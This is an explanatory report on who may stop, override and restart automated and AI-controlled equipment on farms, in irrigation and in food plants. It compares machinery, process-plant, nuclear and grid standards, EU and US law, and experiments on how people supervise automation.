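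After any stop, an operator has to initiate the restart. The sensors must confirm that the hazard zone is clear, and someone at the machine must also confirm the start, unless a risk assessment shows that no significant hazard will arise. This is sensible for a single tractor that has stopped near a footpath. But if a dust cloud stops thirty weeding robots and one farmhand needs twenty minutes to reach and check each one, the last robot restarts after ten hours. A manufacturer that wants to permit quicker remote restarts has to show in its risk assessment that they will create no significant hazard.

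The manufacturer also uses risk assessment to decide how long a machine may keep working after it loses communication and what its safe state is. Two brands of robot in neighbouring fields could therefore respond differently to the same network failure.

ISO defines the safe state as one with an acceptable level of risk for the operator or a bystander. The definition doesn't cover crop losses, so a harvester that stands idle in ripe grain until it rains is still in a safe state.

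ISO (2024) has since replaced the 2018 edition with four parts. It drops the earlier exclusion of machinery for farmyards and barns, so it may now cover a robot that pushes feed along a cowshed. It still excludes forestry and travel on public roads, and it does not apply to machines built before its publication. A more specific standard for a type of machine takes precedence.

Part 1 also defines three terms. On a partially automated machine, an operator stays in control throughout, even if the machine adjusts some settings itself. A semi-autonomous machine works without an operator for part of its cycle, and an autonomous one for all of it. ISO says these terms describe combinations of functions rather than grades of machine, and it chose not to use the car industry's six-level scale. A buyer therefore can't tell from the word "autonomous" who may stop or restart a particular machine.

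The machine's supervisory system may have gained authority between the two editions. The 2018 edition defined it as a means of informing the operator, while a draft of the new Part 1 redefined it as a system that is aware of its situation and can make decisions (ISO, 2022). The draft also defines an "enabled" machine as one whose automated functions may run once it receives a valid command or signal, without specifying that a person must send it. This could allow automatic restarts, but the definitions alone are not enough to tell. The free preview of Part 1 ends before the detailed clauses on start-up, operating states and faults, which are in the paid text of the 2024 standard. Farmers have to pay to check a supplier's claims against the standard, and Part 4 alone costs 181 Swiss francs (ISO, 2024).

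### Obstacles, boundaries and tests

Part 2 deals with the systems that detect obstacles. ISO (2024) acknowledges in the final draft that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. Crops may hide a person, low sun may blind a camera, and a laser scanner may point at the sky when the tractor pitches. Errors can also cause needless stops, for example when software classifies passable grass as an obstacle.

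The draft requires designers to restrict adjustments that go beyond the manufacturer's limits. This partly answers who may block a stop. If a tractor halts at every tall thistle, the farmer can't lower its sensitivity beyond those limits to end the halts, so he has to ask the manufacturer for better detection or cut the thistles.

The draft also lists fog, dust and satellite-positioning errors as causes, and each can affect every machine in a district at once. It suggests combining different types of sensor. A thermal camera, for example, may still detect a person in the dark, but a tractor's obstacle sensors do not correct a regional positioning fault.

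Part 3 covers machines that work inside a designated zone. It sets principles for the systems that keep a machine inside the boundary, but not for the zone itself (ISO, 2024). According to the draft, the excluded matters could include the zone's location and whether its boundary is natural, man-made or virtual (ISO, 2022). Someone else therefore has to decide, for example, whether a hedge is enough to keep walkers out, and that decision affects how often the machine has to stop for people.

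Part 4 covers testing. ISO (2024) lists inspection, measurement, physical tests, simulation and analysis as methods of verification. Tests may include fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault, such as by disconnecting a sensor, to see how the machine responds. Validation then checks whether the methods were suitable, whether the machine reduces risk as intended, whether its safety controls are reliable enough and whether the user has the necessary information. None of these checks measures how much a stop harms the crop or how long a fleet takes to restart. A manufacturer could measure both in its own trials fairly cheaply.

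### Process plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have had automatic stops for decades and have more detailed rules for overriding them. IEC 61511, the process-plant standard, sets rules for when staff need to bypass a shutdown system, for example to replace a sensor without closing the plant. A key or password must prevent unauthorised use of the bypass. The plant must also set a time limit for the bypass and provide some other protection while it is in place.

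In a cheese factory, a technician might bypass an ammonia detector on the refrigeration system for two hours during a repair while a colleague stands by with a portable detector. If the repair takes longer, they must get new permission or shut the system down. Without a time limit, a bypass meant to last a morning can still be in place the following year.

Once the safety system has put the process in a safe state, it has to stay there until someone resets it, unless the designers specified otherwise. They can permit an automatic reset if they decide on it in advance and record the decision. The standard also normally requires a manual way to trigger the shutdown without relying on the safety computer.

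IEEE 603, which sets criteria for safety systems in nuclear power stations, gives the machine more authority. Once a protective action begins, whether automatically or by hand, it must run to completion. An operator must then deliberately return the system to normal. This prevents a brief improvement in the readings from interrupting a shutdown, which might leave the reactor in a worse condition than before the shutdown began. Ordinary control commands can't cancel the sequence, though the standard doesn't rule out deliberate intervention by an operator.

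Even a reactor needs more than a shutdown to be safe. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off roughly 6 or 7 percent of its full-power heat, so the cooling has to continue. Similarly, a farmer who halted feeding and egg collection in a barn would keep the fans running.

IEEE 603 also allows operating bypasses, which switch off a protective function when it would prevent normal operation, such as during start-up. The safety system must block a bypass if conditions don't permit it. If conditions change so that an active bypass is no longer permitted, the system must remove it, restore the permitted conditions or start the protective action. A frost pump could work in a similar way. The grower could bypass the automatic stop on a freezing night, and the controller could restore the stop once the local thermometer rose above 3 °C, so that a tired grower would not have to remember to do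 it.

### Power grids, pipelines and milk

On a power grid, the frequency of the alternating current falls when demand exceeds supply. If the frequency falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, and the whole grid may black out. To prevent this, relays automatically cut off some customers, a measure called under-frequency load shedding. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, mandatory load shedding starts at 49 hertz and continues in steps if the frequency keeps falling.

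Relays disconnect power lines without anyone approving each cut, because the grid's frequency can collapse within seconds. Grid companies decide in advance which lines the relays may disconnect, and they can spare lines that supply hospitals. Control rooms normally decide when to reconnect customers, since reconnecting everyone at once could cause a new shortage. A farm has no say in when its line is disconnected, even if the line supplies a barn full of chickens. Farmers who want their ventilation fans to keep running need either a place on the list of protected customers or a generator.

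Pipeline engineers have been more reluctant to let valves close automatically. An automatic shut-off valve closes when pressure or flow readings at the valve suggest a rupture, while a remote-control valve closes on command from a control room. US rules from 2022 accept both types on most new large pipelines if the operator can close the valve within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. Engineers hesitate to use automatic valves largely because of false closures. If a town loses gas in winter, technicians may have to visit every house to turn off appliances and relight them safely, which can take days. An irrigation main is usually easier to refill, although trapped air can damage the pipes if the water returns too quickly.

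The best-established automatic halt in food production is probably the pasteuriser's flow-diversion valve, which sends underheated milk back. Under the US Pasteurized Milk Ordinance, a model code that most states follow, an inspector seals the controls so that the plant can't lower the temperature limit to keep production going. If the valve loses power or compressed air, it moves to the diverting position. Once the milk is hot enough again, the controller restores forward flow without human intervention.

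| Provision | Who or what may stop | Who may block the stop | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, ISO 13850 | Anyone who reaches the button | Nobody | A person, after a manual reset |
| Driverless field machine, ISO 18497 (2018 edition) | The machine, or an operator on site or at a remote station | Nobody may start the machine while an obstacle is in the hazard zone | An operator, usually at the machine |
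| Process plant, IEC 61511 | The safety system, or a person by a separate manual control | Authorised staff, for a limited time and with other protection | A person who resets it, unless the designers specified otherwise |
| Nuclear plant, IEEE 603 | The safety system or an operator | An operator, by a permitted bypass or a deliberate intervention | An operator |
| Under-frequency load shedding | A relay | Grid companies, which exempt some lines in advance | Usually the control room |
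| Pipeline rupture valve | An automatic valve or the control room | Depends on the design | Usually the operating company, after checks |
| Milk pasteuriser | The temperature controller | Nobody at the plant | The controller, once the milk is hot enough |

The pasteuriser's automatic restart is an exception, and it works because the thermometer that triggered the diversion also shows when the danger is over. A pressure gauge on a burst main can't show that, because the pressure may recover after the valve closes even though the pipe is still broken.

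### Handing control to and from an AI system

These older provisions were not written with learned models in mind. ISO and IEC's TS 8200 (2024) is a technical specification on the controllability of AI systems, meaning that a person or another outside agent can intervene in how a system works. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, its main concerns are observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification of controllability. The specification provides a general framework and doesn't set out who may halt a farm, but an irrigation example shows what each concern involves.

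Suppose a model has just closed a canal intake and the grower wants to take over. She first has to observe the system's state, including the valve's actual position, the reading that prompted the closure, and whether the model is still sending commands. The word "closed" on a screen may indicate the command rather than the valve's position.

Control then has to pass from the model to her. If the model releases control before she has connected, nobody controls the valve. If it doesn't release control, she may open the valve only for the model to close it again. The transfer also takes time and attention. She may need ten minutes to understand the situation, which hardly matters for a field of maize but could be too long for a poultry house.

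The link might fail partway through a handover, leaving it unclear whether the grower or the model is in control. Designers need to preset a response, such as having the local controller follow a fixed timetable until either the grower or the model confirms that it has taken control.

Verification means testing that the transfer works. After 20 drills without a failure, a grower can be 95 percent confident only that the transfer fails less than about one time in seven. Daytime drills with a good phone signal also provide little evidence that it would work in a storm at night, so some drills should take place with the network switched off.

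Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that greater AI autonomy in critical infrastructure is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. A network failure can remove all three abilities at once. If their condition is right, a model that has considerable autonomy in normal operation should hand over to a simpler local controller when the network fails.

### Features of the automatic stops that people accept

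Automatic stops in dairies, grids and process plants usually have a narrow trigger, a directly measured variable, simple logic and a known safe state. These features let engineers test the stop thoroughly and let operators predict it. They also make it easier to work out why a stop happened.

A precautionary halt by a learned model has few of them. The comparison below uses a model that closes a canal intake when the water looks unusual, and a driverless tractor with a learned model that recognises people in camera images.

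| Feature | Milk pasteuriser | Driverless tractor | Model that monitors canal water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Yes, milk below a set temperature | Yes, a person or object in the hazard zone | No, many things make water unusual |
| Directly measured variable | Yes | Partly, since software interprets the image | No, the model infers contamination |
| Simple logic | Yes | No | No |
| Known safe state | Yes, the milk returns for reheating | Usually, standing still in the field | Only for a limited time, and not during frost |

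A stop whose logic is hard to check may be acceptable if false alarms do little harm and the equipment can restart easily. On the tractor, for example, nobody can fully trace how the camera system recognises a pedestrian, but a needless stop typically delays work by only a few minutes, whereas failing to detect someone could kill them.

The canal model could meet this weaker test on a June evening. A false alarm does little damage if the model may close the intake for only half an hour and must call the grower at once. The case for letting it close the intake for several days is much weaker, and it should have no authority to close the intake during frost protection.

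The grower could also change the trigger. Sewage usually contains ammonium, which a probe can measure. The model could flag unusual water for sampling, while a simple controller closed the intake if the ammonium exceeded a fixed limit. This arrangement has all four features, provided that the closure is short or the farm has another source of water. But the probe would miss a pesticide spill, which the model might detect, so it may be worth letting the model close the intake briefly as well.

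### Whether stopped means safe, and many stops together

ISO 18497 comes closest to treating a stopped machine as safe, because it defines safety by the risk to people nearby. This is reasonable for a tractor in a field, but a supplier who applied it to barn ventilation could create a serious hazard. ISO 13850 takes a similar approach, except for linked machinery. IEC 61511 instead requires designers to define the safe state for each safety function, so they can specify that a pump or fan must keep running.

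Most of these provisions apply to a single machine or site. IEEE 603, for example, covers the protection of each nuclear unit separately, even though several reactors shutting down in the same grid disturbance would worsen the power shortage.

IEC 61511 requires designers to identify process states that are safe individually but create a new hazard when they occur together. The classic example is a chemical plant where several units release gas at once to the same flare, a tall pipe that burns it off. The flare can handle the gas from one unit but may not be able to burn the gas from all of them.

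A canal can have the same problem. Suppose 400 farms each draw 20 litres a second, and a shared false alarm closes all their intakes. Water keeps entering the canal, so the 8 cubic metres a second that the farms were drawing now accumulates there. If the canal is 30 kilometres long and 8 metres wide, with half a metre between the water and the top of its banks, it overflows and floods the fields in a little over four hours, even though every intake is in its safe state.

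IEC 61511 applies to a plant's own safety systems, so it would not require any individual farmer to identify the risk that a shared canal will overflow when many farms close their intakes at once. The water authority is better placed to look for this hazard. It could build a spillway, or link the canal's inlet gate to the farm intakes so that less water enters the canal as more of them close.

The authority could instead close the intakes in stages, much as load shedding disconnects customers in steps until the frequency recovers. A quarter of the farms could close their intakes immediately while the others wait for a laboratory result. With only 100 intakes closed, the canal would take almost 17 hours to overflow. But if the contamination were real, the other 300 farms would spread it on their crops while they waited. Staged closure is therefore a reasonable response to an uncertain warning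 about silt, but if sewage is confirmed, every farm should close its intake and the authority should cut the flow upstream.

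## What the law and official guidance require

As of October 2026, few laws would require a water authority to plan how to close farm intakes in stages. The European Union's main law on AI does not list food production as a critical use. The binding rules for farms mostly protect animals in ventilated barns and people near moving machines, and the most complete official guidance on AI in industrial control is voluntary.

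### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Most of the detailed requirements in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, guard against trusting its output too readily, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". A business that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

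Human-on-the-loop control is enough to comply with Article 14, which does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand. A high-risk model could close a valve without approval, but the overseer would need a way to reopen it. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise read the Act as permitting fully automated operation, as long as people can oversee the system. The measures they list include built-in limits that the system cannot override.

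The stop button has to halt the AI system, but not necessarily the equipment the system runs. In a poultry house, the button could disconnect the model and switch the fans to an ordinary thermostat. A button that cut power to the fans would endanger the birds, but it might not break the law. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Article 14 is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so harm to the birds would count only indirectly.

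### Food is missing from the list

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include food production. *Recital 55* explains that failures in the listed services may endanger life and health on a large scale and appreciably disrupt social and economic life. A regional halt in food production could do the same, but a recital cannot add a sector to the list.

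The omission is odd because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which includes large food processors and wholesalers. A government can designate a big dairy as a critical entity, yet a model that can stop that dairy's pasteurisers is not high-risk under point 2. Once designated, the dairy must plan how to restore its service after a disruption and report serious incidents, normally within 24 hours. Those duties begin ten months after the government notifies the business, so by about mid-2027 if governments met their deadlines.

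The European Commission could probably close this gap without new legislation. Article 7 lets it add uses in areas that Annex III already covers, including critical infrastructure. The Commission would have to show that the new use is at least as risky as the existing ones.

Adding food might still change little for the halts that matter most in a shock, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define a safety component narrowly. It must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity against dangers that would injure people or damage property. A system that triggers a safe stop in dangerous conditions can qualify, but one that only gives advice or improves efficiency does not.

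Under this test, interrupting a service does not by itself make a system high-risk. The guidelines exclude a traffic-flow tool while noting that it may affect service availability. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also excludes a model that forecasts power grid imbalances, even though its errors could disturb the electricity supply, because the link to harm is indirect. By the same reasoning, a scheduling model that wrongly cancelled a week's irrigation would not be high-risk even if food were on the list.

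The page's examples are not entirely consistent. A model that detects anomalies in grid data falls inside the class when it supports decisions on matters such as shutdowns, but a similar model falls outside it when an operator checks its findings. A supplier could therefore cite an example for either classification.

Under the guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. If an irrigation system did fall under point 2, an independent pressure switch on the main might take the AI model out of the high-risk class. This is an incentive for good design, but the model could still stop the water, and Article 14 would no longer guarantee that anyone could reverse its decision.

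### Whether "supply of water" could include irrigation

The draft guidelines define the supply of water more narrowly than ordinary language does, using the list of essential services under the resilience directive. The definition covers the supply and distribution of drinking water and the collection, treatment and disposal of waste water. It does not include irrigation, so it would not cover a canal company that delivers water to 400 farms.

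Both of the European Commission's water examples concern drinking water. One is an AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system, and the other is a model that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. The same sewage model would fall outside point 2 if a salad grower used it to close her canal intake.

Shared networks are harder to classify. Suppose a utility's single trunk main serves a town and fifty farms. A model that closes the main after a burst protects the town's drinking water, so it could be high-risk. Article 14 would then apply even if the closure also cut off the farms. A model that controls only the farms' branch pipe would probably not be high-risk. Treated waste water is also hard to classify, because the treatment works may fall under point 2 while the pump that spreads the water on a field does not.

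Even a drinking-water model is high-risk only if a member state has designated its user as a critical entity, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). A small water company may therefore have no Article 14 duties when it uses a model, while a larger company using an identical one needs full human oversight.

These readings could change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026). The Act's reliance on the resilience directive makes it unlikely that a court would read "water" more broadly. An irrigation company that wants the protections of Article 14 can demand them in its purchase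 contract without waiting for a court ruling.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, just before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

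Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, so a manufacturer who first sells a water-control system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which would matter for a public water board.

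The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. They excluded systems meant solely to optimise performance, automate work or make a service more efficient. Two models that control the same valve could therefore be subject to different legal duties because one supplier advertises protection against bursts and the other advertises lower water bills. A buyer can judge the danger better from the commands a model can send than from its legal classification.

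### Driverless machines and the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers harvesting robots and other driverless field machines. It also covers equipment mounted on tractors, but tractors themselves mostly come under a separate approval law.

The regulation describes autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can maintain its essential safety functions in its travel and working area without constant human involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, a remote link that gives a person information and alerts. The supervisor may also use it to stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only if she can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

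Under this last requirement, if a network failure cut the supervisory link to every harvesting robot in a district, all of them would have to stop, including those in fields with no people in them. A day's delay in weeding may do little harm, but a vegetable grower who can delay harvest by only one day before the crop spoils would lose two days of harvest in a three-day failure.

Remote starting helps with recovery. Checking thirty stopped robots on site could take one farmhand ten hours, but a supervisor checking each one by camera in two minutes would finish in an hour. The cameras need the network, so she cannot begin until it is working again.

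For machines in general, the regulation permits an automatic restart if it creates no hazard. A barn fan behind a guard can therefore restart by itself after a brief power cut. An automatic restart would be much harder to justify for a conveyor that workers reach into.

The 2026 amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery and directed the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, the human-oversight rule, and must apply by 2 August 2028. A learned model that stops a harvester when it detects a person may therefore eventually be subject to a version of that rule, even though Annex III does not list food production.

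### A legal duty to keep barns ventilated

Directive 98/58/EC, adopted in 1998, is the EU law that deals most directly with a harmful halt on a farm. Where animals' health and well-being depend on artificial ventilation, their keeper must have a backup system that will renew enough air if the main system fails, and an alarm that warns of a breakdown. The keeper must also test the alarm regularly, inspect essential automatic equipment at least once a day, and either repair any defect immediately or protect the animals in some other way. National laws put these duties into effect, which apply whether a thermostat or an AI model controls the fans.

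The directive requires an "appropriate" backup but sets no response time. Even with an alarm, a generator that someone has to start by hand is hard to call appropriate if the farmer lives half an hour away and the birds can survive for only 20 minutes. In a hot, fully stocked house, compliance probably requires either an automatic backup or a person close by.

It is also unclear whether a deliberate stop by software counts as a "failure" of the ventilation. The rule's purpose suggests that it should, since the animals need air whatever the reason for the stop. A cautious farmer would make sure the backup does not take commands from the main controller, because one mistaken order could otherwise switch off both the main ventilation and the backup.

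Directive 2007/43/EC adds measurable limits for broiler houses stocked above 33 kilograms of live birds per square metre. When the outside temperature exceeds 30 °C in the shade, the house may be no more than 3 °C warmer than the outside air. The fastest warming that Nimmermark and colleagues calculated was about 10 °C in half an hour. At that rate, a house that began at the outside temperature would exceed the limit in about nine minutes.

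The United States has no comparable federal requirement, because its Animal Welfare Act excludes animals raised for food. American farms rely instead on state law, buyers' contracts and industry advice.

### California's tractors and Montana's infrastructure

California's workplace-safety rules are the strictest on driverless farm machines. A 1977 rule requires self-propelled equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power (Hampton, 2025, *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors*). The operator can then stop the machine, though that wording does not forbid an automatic stop as well. The rule does not cover fixed pumps or fans.

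In August 2024, the state agency Cal/OSHA clarified that farmers may use driverless vehicles when no field workers are present, because the field is then not a worksite under its jurisdiction. This suits orchard sprayers, which normally run without workers nearby, but it complicates recovery from a mass stop. If employees walk into the orchard to restart eight stalled sprayers, the field may become a worksite again, and the sprayers would then need drivers until the employees leave.

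In November 2024, the agency's standards board announced an advisory committee to examine the rule. As of February 2025, the ban was still in force, and Hampton expected the committee's first hearing in March. Farmers who plan to use driverless machines near employees should check the current wording with Cal/OSHA.

Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act mainly limits government restrictions on computing, but it also covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. It requires the business deploying the system to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards, such as NIST's framework for AI risks. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to disable the AI and return to human control. A policy may include such a switch, but it doesn't guarantee that the switch exists or has been tested. The policy requirement applies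 to an irrigation company or food plant only if it meets the act's definition of a critical infrastructure facility.

### California's time limits for driverless road vehicles

California's 2026 rules for driverless road vehicles show what a more exact duty could look like. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that manufacturers must answer police and other first responders within 30 seconds over a two-way link, and must provide access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can also order vehicles out of an area, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The state proposed the changes after driverless vehicles blocked emergency responders and drove into crime scenes. Some provisions take effect in stages.

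The order requires the car to leave, because a stationary car can still block a fire engine. The state has recognised that stopping is sometimes the wrong response and has named who can order a different one. A similar rule for farms might let a vet or fire officer order a supplier to keep a barn's fans running, or let a water authority order the closure of contaminated intakes.

The 30-second limit would be useful on farms too. If ventilation software stopped the fans in a hot poultry house, a supplier who answered within 30 seconds would leave most of the 10 to 20 minutes the birds have for a repair. But if a faulty update stopped the fans at 400 farms in the same minute, the supplier would need 400 people ready to answer to meet the limit. A command sent to all the systems at once, such as one withdrawing the update, would help far more farms in the time available.

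Such a command can also cause a common-cause failure, since one forged or mistaken order could close every intake in a district. Before giving anyone that power, the authorities would need a way to verify the sender and to cancel a wrong order quickly. An ordinary call centre could handle the remaining queries.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for owners and operators of critical infrastructure in general, so its advice is relevant to food production. The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions. They warn that when an AI system directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

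Much of the advice concerns what should happen when the AI system fails. Owners should set thresholds, such as a drop in the system's accuracy, for switching to conventional automation or manual control. AI systems should fail "without disrupting critical operations", and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace them.

Staff must also be able to run the equipment without the model. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and suggest training people to check AI output with other sensors or their own senses. For example, a farmhand can dig up a handful of soil before accepting a reading that the field is wet.

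The agencies also recommend that, before buying a product, owners ask the supplier whether it can work on site without continuous internet access, and agree that the owner will control when AI features are switched on or off. For a remote pump station, these terms may be more useful than a general promise of human oversight, because they determine whether the pump works when the internet connection is down.

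The document states that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duties. A food company can still make the advice binding on its suppliers by writing it into their contracts.

| Rule or guidance | Status | Farm equipment it reaches | Requirement on stopping or continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14, for uses in Annex III | Law, applies from 2 December 2027 | Probably none, unless a drinking-water or waste-water system also serves farms | A person can override, reverse and stop the AI system |
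| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 | Field robots, conveyors, fans and other machinery | Driverless machines that need remote supervision cannot run without it |
| Directive 98/58/EC | In force through national laws | Barns that depend on artificial ventilation | Backup ventilation and a tested alarm |
| California's operator rule | In force in February 2025, under review | Self-propelled equipment where employees work | An operator at the controls |
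| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Law since 2025 | AI-controlled sites that meet its definition of critical infrastructure | A risk management policy |
| Guidance by CISA and partners | Voluntary | Any critical infrastructure | Human involvement, with a fallback that keeps critical operations running |

### Requiring approval while keeping the service running

The agencies' advice on human involvement can conflict with their advice on continuity. Suppose a grower must approve every watering that an AI model proposes, and a storm cuts off her phone service for three days. The crop gets no water if the controller waits for her approval, but letting the model start the pump itself gives it the kind of control that the agencies tell owners to limit.

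The fallback to conventional automation resolves this case. The grower approves a simple timetable in spring, and the controller follows it whenever the model cannot reach her.

A fallback is less helpful when only the AI model can detect the danger. If the model flags a possible pesticide spill in the canal and the grower is unreachable, falling back to the timetable would keep spraying the suspect water on her salad crop. Closing the intake would prevent that but leave the crop without water. The guidance doesn't say which should take priority. It tells owners to "limit" active AI control, which leaves room for a short closure that the grower has authorised in advance. How long the intake should stay shut depends on how soon the crop needs water and how much harm the contamination could do.

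EU law requires a harvesting robot to stop when it loses the remote supervision it depends on, because it might injure someone. It also requires a backup to keep the air moving when a barn's ventilation fails, because the animals might die. Both rules can apply on the same farm during the same network failure, so a supplier who gives every device the same response to a lost signal would break one of them.

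None of these rules covers what happens when hundreds of farms use their fallbacks at the same time. For example, the models on 400 farms might normally spread irrigation through the night so that about 100 pumps run at a time, drawing 30 kilowatts each and 3 megawatts in total. If a network failure returned all 400 controllers to timetables that start at ten o'clock, demand would rise to 12 megawatts. On a local grid already short of power, this could trigger load shedding and stop the pumps anyway. The water authority or the electricity company could prevent this by giving each farm a different starting time in advance, but individual growers have little reason to think of it.

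## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Rules that call for human oversight assume that the overseer will catch the controller's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether people can do this in simulated control rooms and cockpits. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments measure different things.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over when something unexpected happens. Skills fade when people don't use them, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet taking over requires more skill than usual, because an abnormal process often needs unusual actions. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely deal with a real fault.

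According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She also notes that operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A manager called to a hot poultry house doesn't have time to do this before acting.

### Noticing, having time and choosing correctly

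To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice the problem, have enough time to act, and choose the right action. An experiment that measures only one of these can be misleading about how much protection she provides.

Suppose an egg farm's manager notices 90 percent of ventilation faults, can act in time on 60 percent of those, and then chooses correctly 90 percent of the time. She prevents harm in about 49 percent of faults (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9). Software that made all her choices correct would raise this to 54 percent. A small backup fan that slowed the warming, so that she could act in time on 90 percent of the faults she notices, would raise it to 73 percent. An experiment showing that AI advice improves people's decisions would therefore be a poor reason for this farm to buy the software before the fan.

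### Losing track of an automated process

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer.

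Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend a more general version of this finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They expect a higher degree of automation (DOA) to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails, much as taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments.

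The conditions in each experiment were ranked by the amount of automation and by people's performance. Agreement between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones, averaged +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

The trade-off was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only supplied information with automation that also helped select or carry out the action. The average correlations were +0.68 and −0.90, although the second comes from only two experiments. These correlations measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much. They suggest that a grower who reads a soil-moisture estimate and decides for herself whether to stop the pump will cope better with a software failure than one whose software decides.

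Other results are more favourable to automation. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that workload in a complex control environment fell as automation increased, even during disruption. Participants also performed most consistently with the highest level of automation. A middle level provided much of the benefit and could be cheaper and simpler.

### The argument over the nuclear crews

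The strongest challenge to the lumberjack effect is a study of licensed nuclear crews, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). The crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a complete power station. Their awareness rose with the degree of automation, and more automation did not make them worse at dealing with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex workplaces.

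Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computerised procedures kept working and helping the crews. In a similar farm experiment, a pipe would burst while the irrigation model continued to give good advice. This would show whether the model helps people deal with equipment faults, but not whether they can manage without it.

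They also object that the experiment's measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Each condition had only eight crews, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Still, the crews' own ratings suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

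Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open, which seems right. For food production, the nuclear results are encouraging about burst pipes and failed fans that occur while the controller is working. They are much less reassuring about a controller that orders a mistaken halt, which is the case where the person is supposed to be the safeguard.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. It can lead to two kinds of error. An error of omission occurs when the machine fails to give a warning and the person misses the danger too. For example, if an irrigation model fails to detect a burst main, the manager may not check the flow meter. An error of commission occurs when the person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to close the canal intake because harmless silt has coloured the water.

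How often people accept advice is a poor measure of this bias. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a language-model assistant with a dashboard in industrial tasks, points out that there is no agreed correct rate of acceptance. Many studies therefore also consider whether the advice was correct, and some recent ones consider whether the person's own decision was correct.

Suppose a model recommends closing an intake 100 times and is right 90 times. The figures below are invented.

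| Supervisor | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Checks carefully | 85 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 88 | 92 |
| Rejects one in ten without much thought | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 | 82 |

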